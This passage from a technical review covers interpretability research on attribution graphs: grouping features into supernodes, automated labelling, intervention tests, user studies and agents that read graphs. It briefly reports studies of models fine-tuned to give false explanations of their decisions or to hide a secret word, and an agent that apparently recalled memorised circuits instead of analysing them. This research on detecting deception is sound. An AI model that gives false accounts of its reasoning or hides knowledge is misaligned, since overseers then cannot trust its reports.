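Before merging, a has almost twice as much influence as b, but afterwards b has slightly more. The average gives p and q equal weight, although p has much more influence on y. Weighting p and q by their total influence on y (0.62 and 0.28) would restore the original totals, but the false route would remain. It is therefore safer to calculate influence on the full graph and use the supernodes only to display the result.

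Other merges shorten paths. If the reader merges p and r instead, the strongest route from a to y drops from three edges to two. The shorter path is useful when the merged features do the same job, as in the long series of Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph, but it hides an intermediate step when they do different jobs.

Grouping features into supernodes can create cycles, even though the full graph has none. In the per-layer graph, Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, after which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other through later layers. If a reader puts all the Copenhagen features in one supernode and all the Denmark features in another, each supernode has an edge to the other. A backward search can then loop between them, and the reader can no longer tell which idea came first.

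### Three ways to automate grouping

*Circuit Tracing* (March 2025) reports attempts to cluster features by their output directions and by their edges in the graph, and concludes that no automated method could produce all the groupings the researchers needed. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) cites a practitioner's estimate, from a recorded panel discussion, that an experienced person needs about two hours to read one graph. Birardi and Paulo's system and two others from 2026 try to reduce this work, each using different evidence about what a feature does.

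Arora and colleagues group neurons by where their input comes from and which outputs they promote. For each prompt, they pair a neuron's list of input attributions with a second list, which gives its contribution to each of the five most likely next tokens. To compare two neurons, the researchers calculate how similar their input lists are (*u*) and how similar their output lists are (*v*). Both measures are 1 for lists that point the same way, and the researchers set negative values to zero. They combine the two as

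similarity = 2uv / (u + v).

If u is 0.9 and v is 0.1, the result is 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. Two neurons therefore count as similar only if both their inputs and their effects match. The researchers average this result over all the prompts on which both neurons appear, then use a clustering algorithm to divide the neurons into a chosen number of groups.

The paper compared this method with several others on its questions about state capitals. The table gives some of the results for 64 groups. Cohesion is the silhouette score, which is higher when neurons are more like their own group than like the nearest other group. The last column gives the share of within-group pairs in which the two neurons have opposite effects on every output.

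| Method | Variation in group size | Cohesion | Pairs with opposite effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen method | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.0% |
| Variant with an ordinary average and no normalization | 2.04 | 0.27 | 5.2% |
| K-means, a standard clustering method | 4.16 | 0.02 | 10.3% |
| Spectral clustering on the combined lists | 7.12 | −0.18 | 22.5% |

The chosen method didn't have the best cohesion score, but its groups were much more even in size and almost never mixed neurons with opposite effects, which satisfies one of Anthropic's rules. The cohesion score depends on the same kind of lists the algorithm used to form the groups, so it can't show whether a person would find the groups useful.

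Birardi and Paulo group features using a small set of extra prompts, which they call probes. A language model picks out the main concepts in the original prompt and writes four or five probes about them, such as a sentence stating that Austin is the capital city of Texas. The researchers record how each feature responds to every probe, then use fixed rules to assign it a type and a name. A feature that is consistently most active on the same content word is named after that word. A feature in a late enough layer that is most active on words such as "is" or "the" just before a content word becomes a "say" feature for that content word. Two other types cover features that respond to several related words and features that are active across much of the text. Features with the same type and name form a supernode.

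The probes can correct a misleading first impression of a feature. On the Dallas prompt, one feature is most active on "is" and looks like a detector for that word. On the probes, it also responds to "the" and "as". In these places "capital" comes soon afterwards, so the rules label the feature "say capital".

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* takes the simplest approach. OpenAI's GPT-5 mini writes a description of each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses. It then sorts the descriptions into groups, starting with the 50 most influential features, and merges, renames or drops groups. Its instructions are to keep features for a concept separate from features that promote saying it, and to leave out features that reflect only grammar. This costs about five cents for a heavily pruned graph and about 60 cents for one with nearly 600 features.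 But the model isn't given the edges, layers or token positions, so it can't use Anthropic's rules about how features affect one another.

### Coherent groups and useful groups

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* compares its feature groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs of Gemma-2 2B, using two tests. In one, a language model reads a description of a group and picks the one of ten feature descriptions that belongs to the group. In the other, it picks the five of ten texts that activate the group's features.

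| Grouping | Finds the feature | Finds the texts |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% |
| Automated, 100 most influential features | 83.1% | 82.1% |
| Automated, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% |
| Random groups | 22.1% | 54.7% |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% |

Automated grouping's large lead in finding features is probably misleading. GPT-5 mini formed its groups by comparing written descriptions, which is also how this test works. People may have grouped features for reasons the descriptions don't mention, such as shared edges. The test with texts is fairer, and the two kinds of grouping do about equally well on it.

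Both tests measure whether the members of a group have something in common. On arithmetic, this turned out to be a poor guide to whether the groups explain anything. The same system produced 1,885 supernodes from about 200 addition prompts, and only 12 had names describing an arithmetic mechanism. About two thirds named symbols in the prompt, such as particular digits or the plus sign, and most of the rest were about saying numbers. A group like "digit 4" can be coherent, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know how a model adds. In a sample of 20 of these graphs, the language model still picked the right feature 87% of the time.

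Arora and colleagues had more success with arithmetic, perhaps because they compared neurons across 10,000 sums instead of relying on descriptions. One of their groups is active mainly when the total is near 40 or 140, and another when the total is even. These resemble the simple rules earlier researchers found. But when Arora and colleagues switched off or doubled each group's activity in turn on 18 + 24, the model's top answer never changed. Grouping the neurons this way therefore reveals patterns in the computation, but not which ones the answer depends on.

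Questions about capitals are easier because the intermediate step has a name. In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, the system found a supernode for that step in 97 of 100 graphs. Two of the other three graphs contained the right features, but the system hadn't grouped them, and the third had none of them.

This is good evidence that the system can find a step of a known kind. But a step counts as found if the expected name appears in a supernode's label, so the score doesn't test whether the rest of the grouping is right. GPT-5 mini is also given the prompt and the predicted answer, and could surely infer Texas from Dallas without the feature descriptions. It is instructed to take names only from those descriptions, but it might not. Interventions provide a separate check, since suppressing these supernodes reduced the probability of the correct capital and doubling their activity increased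 it.

A coherent group can hide this same step. One of the 64 groups that Arora and colleagues generated automatically, labelled "Dallas Texas", combines the city and the state, which they had kept separate in an earlier manual analysis. This is probably because input attributions trace all the way back to the prompt. Neurons for Texas depend on the word "Dallas" just as neurons for Dallas do, so their attributions look alike. Setting the combined group to zero lowered the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7%, so the group matters to the answer. But a reader of the merged graph couldn't tell whether the model had gone from Dallas to Texas before reaching Austin.

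### Coverage and control

Birardi and Paulo's system put 458 of the 1,182 features in its Dallas graph into eight supernodes. A person annotating the same prompt on Neuronpedia used 21 features in five supernodes. The automated groups captured more of the influence that flows from the prompt to the output, with a replacement score of 0.53 compared with 0.30. The higher score is unsurprising with more than 20 times as many features, and it doesn't make the groups more meaningful.

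Their intervention test gives more information about the labels. They tried to change the answer from one state's capital to another's by suppressing the supernodes for the original city, state or capital and activating those for the target. With Austin as the target, this worked for 40 of the 49 other states using the automated groups and for 38 using the human ones. Using the same number of random features from the same layers never worked. Using the most influential features, chosen without regard to their labels, worked for six states at most.

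A difference of two states is too small to show that either kind of grouping is better. The comparison also covers only half of each swap. Nobody had annotated the other 49 graphs by hand, so the automated system supplied the groups to suppress in both cases. The small human groups did nearly as well as the much larger automated ones, so controlling the answer may not require most of the extra features.

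Across all 2,450 pairs of states, the automated groups redirected the answer 72.8% of the time, compared with 0.7% for random features. On three other kinds of question, the rates were 77.8% for book authors, 41.7% for company founders and 18.9% for painters' first names. These are best-case figures because Birardi and Paulo tried seven combinations of supernodes for each pair and searched for a better strength when the standard one failed, although they gave the random features the same chances. All four kinds of question have two steps, so the results don't show how well the rules work on prompts with a different structure.

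### When a label and an intervention disagree

Even a well-chosen group of features can be badly named. Arora and colleagues scored descriptions of eight supernodes they had built by hand for the Dallas question. A language model read each description and predicted which tokens the group depended on or which outputs it promoted, and the score was the correlation between the predictions and the real values. For inputs, descriptions written by an expert averaged 0.779 and those written by a model averaged 0.774. For outputs, the model's descriptions scored much higher than the expert's, at 0.812 against 0.648.

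The model had some advantages over the expert. It wrote 20 descriptions of each group, and only the best-scoring one counted. For outputs, Claude Haiku 4.5 both wrote the descriptions and made the predictions from them, so it may have predicted better from its own wording than from the expert's. The averages also hide failures, such as the model's score of 0.437 for inputs to "say Austin", where the expert scored 0.665.

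The automatic names aren't stable either. In the appendix, the group called "Los Angeles California" in one list appears as "state tokens" in another. A reader looking for the intermediate step between Los Angeles and Sacramento might recognize it under the first name but miss it under the second.

In another experiment by Arora and colleagues, some names predicted the wrong effect. They studied a prompt in which a hurried user has five pills left and can't remember which to take. Llama 3.1 8B sometimes advises taking all five. They formed 20 groups from about 150 variants of the prompt, changed each group's activity, and had another model judge 50 responses each time. Without any change, 28% of the responses were harmful.

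| Label of the group | Harmful responses when switched off | Harmful responses when doubled |
|---|---|---|
| pills safety redirect | 88% | 20% |
| medication safety deflection | 0% | 38% |
| unsafe pill advice framing | 56% | 38% |

The first label fits, because the model gave far more harmful advice when that group was switched off. The results for the other two groups were the opposite of what their labels imply. Harmful responses disappeared when the researchers switched off the group labeled as deflecting to safety, and doubled when they switched off the group labeled as framing unsafe advice. This may be because the labels reflect each group's effect on the first token of the response, while the harm depends on everything the model writes after that. A reader who relied on the labels alone would have chosen the wrong group to strengthen.

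## People and software agents as readers of attribution graphs

Researchers label and group features to make attribution graphs readable, but they have done little to measure how well anyone reads them. One small study gave students a web tool that includes circuit tracing. Other researchers got mixed results when they tested software agents, which are language models that use tools or reports about a model's internals to answer questions about it.

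### Eighteen students and three kinds of analysis

ELIA is a web tool for people with no training in interpretability. Eidt and Feldhus (2026), in *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, built it to analyse OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters. It has three pages:

- a heatmap of how much each token of the prompt influenced each token of the output;
- a map that places the prompt among types of task, such as translating a word or naming a capital, according to the model's internal activity;
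- a circuit trace, in which a node-link diagram leads layer by layer from the prompt through active features to the output.

On every page, a second model that can process images writes an explanation of what the reader sees.

The participants were 18 computer science undergraduates, most of whom had little or moderate experience with language models. In sessions of about an hour, they rated the three pages, answered three multiple-choice questions about each and were interviewed. Novices got 95% of the questions right, intermediates 98% and experts 100%.

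These scores combine all three pages, so there is no separate result for circuits, but it can't have been low. If everyone had scored only 95% overall and made every mistake on the circuit page, they would still have answered about 85% of the circuit questions correctly. The paper doesn't include the questions, so readers can't sort them into the 2006 categories. A question about which layer has the most active feature would only require reading off a value, while a question about how "France" leads to "Paris" would require tracing a path.

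Eidt and Feldhus found no significant correlation between experience and score (0.30, p = 0.23). They take this as a sign that the written explanations helped novices catch up, and in the conference abstract they write that ELIA "effectively leveled the playing field". The study can't support this, because scores were so close to the maximum that experience could hardly make a difference, and 18 people are too few to rule out a moderate correlation. Nobody used ELIA without the explanations, so the study can't isolate their effect. Participants also often relied on the person running the session for context.

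Students rated the circuit page and the task map higher than the heatmap page, and the pages' ratings differed significantly. In the interviews, however, the main circuit graph came up as an example of too much information at once. Students preferred the Subnetwork Explorer to the full graph and described it as "very clear". It shows one chosen feature with the features that influence it and those it influences, which suits adjacency and accessibility tasks. It is unknown whether students also read this view more accurately.

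ELIA's circuits are cruder than Anthropic's. Its transcoder has 512 features per layer and was trained on at most 24,000 samples of text. For "The capital of France is", the labels include "country-related terms", "country-related phrases" and "geographical references", spread over many layers. Removing the features ELIA picked changed the output more than removing random ones, so the graph contains some relevant features. But with labels this similar, a reader can't find a distinct intermediate step like Texas in the Dallas graph, and the students' experience may not carry over to graphs that have such a step.

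The written explanations need checking too. ELIA splits each explanation into separate claims and tests them, and 297 of 308 claims about circuits passed. A program checks numbers against the data, but the model that wrote the explanations also judges the claims the program can't check. It approved its own claim that high activation in the last layers suggests the model being explained is confident in its answer, on the grounds that late layers bring information together. That isn't evidence of confidence, which readers can gauge from the probability of the output instead.

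### Fixing a model without understanding it

In the nearest comparable study, *From Attribution to Action* (Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026), eight machine-learning researchers and engineers looked for faults in CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Instead of a graph, they read a table ranking the internal components that contributed most to each prediction. At first, they could only inspect the components. Later, they could also change a component's activity and see the effect on the prediction.

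In one task, words in a picture misled the model. In the other, changing a person's gender changed the job the model assigned to them. Seven of the eight participants identified the first fault, and all eight identified the second. All eight corrected both faults, including people who hadn't worked out what was wrong or which component was responsible.

A person can therefore fix an output without understanding the explanation. This matters for attribution graphs because researchers often test a group of features by checking whether they can use it to change the answer, for example from one state capital to another. Such a test shows that the group has an effect, but not that a reader would draw the right conclusion from the graph.

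No published study appears to have measured people's accuracy on attribution graphs separately for adjacency, accessibility, common-connection and connectivity tasks. Software can calculate the correct answers, so such an experiment would be easy to score. It would show, for instance, whether people who click backwards from an output find the tokens that matter most or stop at the first plausible one.

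### Agents that move through the graph

Tracing a graph by hand takes experts hours. *Circuit Oracle* (Tan, Kabir and colleagues, 2026) gives the work to a group of agents. A researcher asks a question in plain language, such as whether a prediction depends on spurious features, and the agents use tools to move through the graph over several steps, much as a person browses it in Anthropic's interface. To set up a new kind of task, the researcher writes a prompt and adds suitable tools, without training the agents further.

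In one test, the agents had to detect spurious features in the circuit behind a probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity. A probe may learn to rely on such features because they tend to accompany the right answer. For example, a probe for whether a text is about a nurse might respond to words about women. The test combines an accessibility task, finding which features reach the probe, with a judgement about which of them should matter.

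In another test, the agents had to uncover hidden knowledge in models fine-tuned for a game like Taboo, in which the player must not say a secret word.

Tan and colleagues report that Circuit Oracle matched or outperformed methods designed for each task on both tests, and none of those methods used the attribution graph. This is encouraging for a system that can switch tasks with a new prompt and tools. But where Circuit Oracle only matched the other methods, the result doesn't show that the graph contributed anything that couldn't be found more directly.

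Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, tested more directly whether information from inside a model helps. They fine-tuned 720 copies of Gemma-2 2B to make yes-or-no decisions according to hidden rules. For example, a model might be given ten facts about a car and decide whether to buy it, using a rule that depended on one to four of those facts. An agent saw ten of the model's decisions and had to predict others. Some agents had only these examples, while others also had the output of one method for studying the model.

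Zhong and colleagues also trained some models to explain their decisions truthfully, some to give a false rule, and some to give no explanation. The table shows the percentage of decisions that the agents predicted correctly, with a margin of error of about two points.

| What the agent had besides the ten examples | No explanation | Truthful explanation | False explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0 | 73.0 | 75.0 |
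| Circuit tracing | 73.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| The model's own explanation | 76.4 | 81.8 | 73.1 |
| Relevance patching | 79.7 | 79.4 | 78.7 |

Circuit tracing made no reliable difference. Relevance patching, a gradient-based method, helped in all three conditions. It gives each of the ten facts a single score for its relevance to the decision, which directly answers the accessibility question of which inputs matter. An agent with a circuit trace would have to work this out from features, many of which reflect what the facts are about rather than how the model uses them.

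This doesn't contradict the results for Circuit Oracle. Zhong and colleagues' agents received a fixed report for each example and couldn't explore the graph, and the paper lists better ways of presenting circuit traces as future work. The transcoders came from an existing collection for Gemma, so they may have missed part of what the fine-tuned copies had learned, which would have ended up in error nodes. Still, giving a capable language model the output of circuit tracing evidently isn't enough to make it a good reader.

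Agents may also appear to read a circuit when they are recalling a published paper. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) asked an agent to explain the attention heads and MLPs, not transcoder features, in six circuits that human researchers had already described. The agent designed its own experiments and made about 14 tool calls for each component. It matched the published explanations fairly well, but no better overall than a model that received a fixed set of results and answered in one pass.

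Haklay and colleagues found signs that the model behind the agent, Claude Opus 4.1, had memorised at least one of the circuits and could guess others from superficial clues. The same could happen with the Dallas graph, which many papers discuss. An agent could report a step through Texas without looking at the graph, so invented or unpublished cases make a fairer test.

The published explanations can also be wrong. Researchers had described one head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts, the head attended most strongly to that token only 42% of the time. An agent graded against the original description would have lost marks for correctly disagreeing with it.

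### Counting patterns across many graphs

The 2006 taxonomy's overview tasks include looking for patterns and outliers, and software can do some of this for many graphs at once. Neuronpedia lists one such tool, Michael J. Kenney's Circuit-Motifs, which borrows a method from biology. A motif is a small pattern of connections that occurs more often in a network than chance would predict. The tool sorts every set of three nodes by how edges join them and counts each kind.

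Three of these patterns are the kinds of common connection from the addition graph: a shared target, a shared source, and a node between two others. In a fourth pattern, the feedforward loop, one node feeds another both directly and through a third. The invented seven-node graph contains four shared targets, one shared source, five nodes between two others, and one feedforward loop, in which p feeds y directly and through r. Token b also reaches y by two routes, but the longer route passes through two features, so a count of three-node patterns does not include it.

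A graph with more edges will have more of most patterns, so pattern counts need a baseline. In February 2026, Kenney compared each of 99 graphs from Neuronpedia with 1,000 randomly rewired versions that kept the number of edges into and out of every node. All 99 had more feedforward loops than expected. Lindsey and colleagues had already noticed such a loop in the Dallas graph, where a shortcut bypasses Texas.

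The baseline has a problem, however. Kenney describes the rewired graphs as having only forward edges, like the originals, but also reports that patterns with edges in both directions are much rarer than chance. That is impossible if neither set of graphs contains any. If some rewired graphs did have backward edges, part of the excess of feedforward loops follows simply from the originals being acyclic. When three nodes in an acyclic graph are all linked to each other, they must form a feedforward loop, because the only other arrangement is a cycle.

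The counts also don't account for weights, and they barely distinguish kinds of prompt. Arithmetic, factual recall and creative writing prompts gave similar profiles. The method may be more useful for picking out an odd graph than for explaining a typical one.

*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* takes the meaning of the features into account. The researchers started with 1,000 graphs of a model continuing passages from Wikipedia. They grouped the features automatically, then had a language model flag the graphs that looked interesting enough for a person to review. This saves a great deal of time, but no person will review an interesting graph that the language model fails to flag.

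### Which questions still need a picture

Lee and colleagues end their taxonomy with a table of five kinds of graph tool and the tasks each supports. For adjacency and accessibility, crosses mark the suitable tools. For common connections and the connectivity tasks, the labels "visual", "computed" and "interaction" show how a tool helps. The paper doesn't define these labels, but presumably a reader sees a visual answer in the drawing, gets a computed one from the software, and finds an interactive one by selecting things on the screen. Lee and colleagues warn that the table is only an illustration and may not be fully accurate.

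The next table sets those entries beside what software can now do with an attribution graph.

| Question | Support in the 2006 table | Can software answer it? |
|---|---|---|
| Which nodes feed this one directly? | crosses only | yes, with a sorted list |
| Which tokens reach this output? | crosses only | yes, with total influence |
| What do these two features both feed? | interaction or visual | yes, by comparing two lists |
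| What is the main route from this token to the output? | computed or visual, for shortest paths | yes, once someone defines "main" |
| Which node is the bottleneck? | visual, for articulation points | yes, as a share of influence |
| Which features belong together? | computed or visual, for clusters | partly, because someone has to judge the groups |
| Is there anything unexpected here? | crosses only, for overviews | only for patterns that someone has defined |

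The 2006 entries describe particular tools rather than what the tasks require. Articulation points and bridges have only "visual" entries, although standard algorithms find both quickly. A reader no longer needs to trace lines to answer most specific questions about a circuit.

Dawson and colleagues' participants often missed the shortest path and sometimes followed edges that weren't there. Software makes neither mistake on the graph it is given, but it answers only the question someone asks. A request for the shortest path from Dallas to "say Austin" would miss the route through Texas, but someone looking at the diagram would see both routes and might realise they had asked the wrong question.

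A drawing can also show structure that a correct number leaves out. In the invented graph, token b has a total influence of 0.324 on y. Almost a third of that influence arrives by a direct edge and the rest through q and r, but the total doesn't show this split. Anyone who looks at the seven-node diagram will see the two routes without having to think to ask about them.

Nobody will notice much at a glance in a graph with tens of thousands of edges, and ELIA's main graph already overwhelmed some students. In practice, people look at a graph after software has pruned it and somebody has grouped its features, so they can find unexpected structure only if those steps left it in.

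We don't yet know how often a drawing leads people to something they wouldn't have asked about. To find out, researchers could choose graphs with a second, unexpected route to the answer and ask people how the model reached that answer, without mentioning the second route. Half of the participants would get the drawing, and the other half would get a tool for querying the graph.

Readers can also combine a diagram with numerical comparisons of circuits. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit for finding and testing circuits, draws an interactive diagram with a slider for the pruning threshold. From the same kind of data, it produces heatmaps and correlations that compare circuits found with different random seeds, algorithms or tasks. A reader who notices an odd route in the diagram can move the slider to see how easily it disappears, then check whether the circuits agree closely enough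 to justify an intervention on that route.
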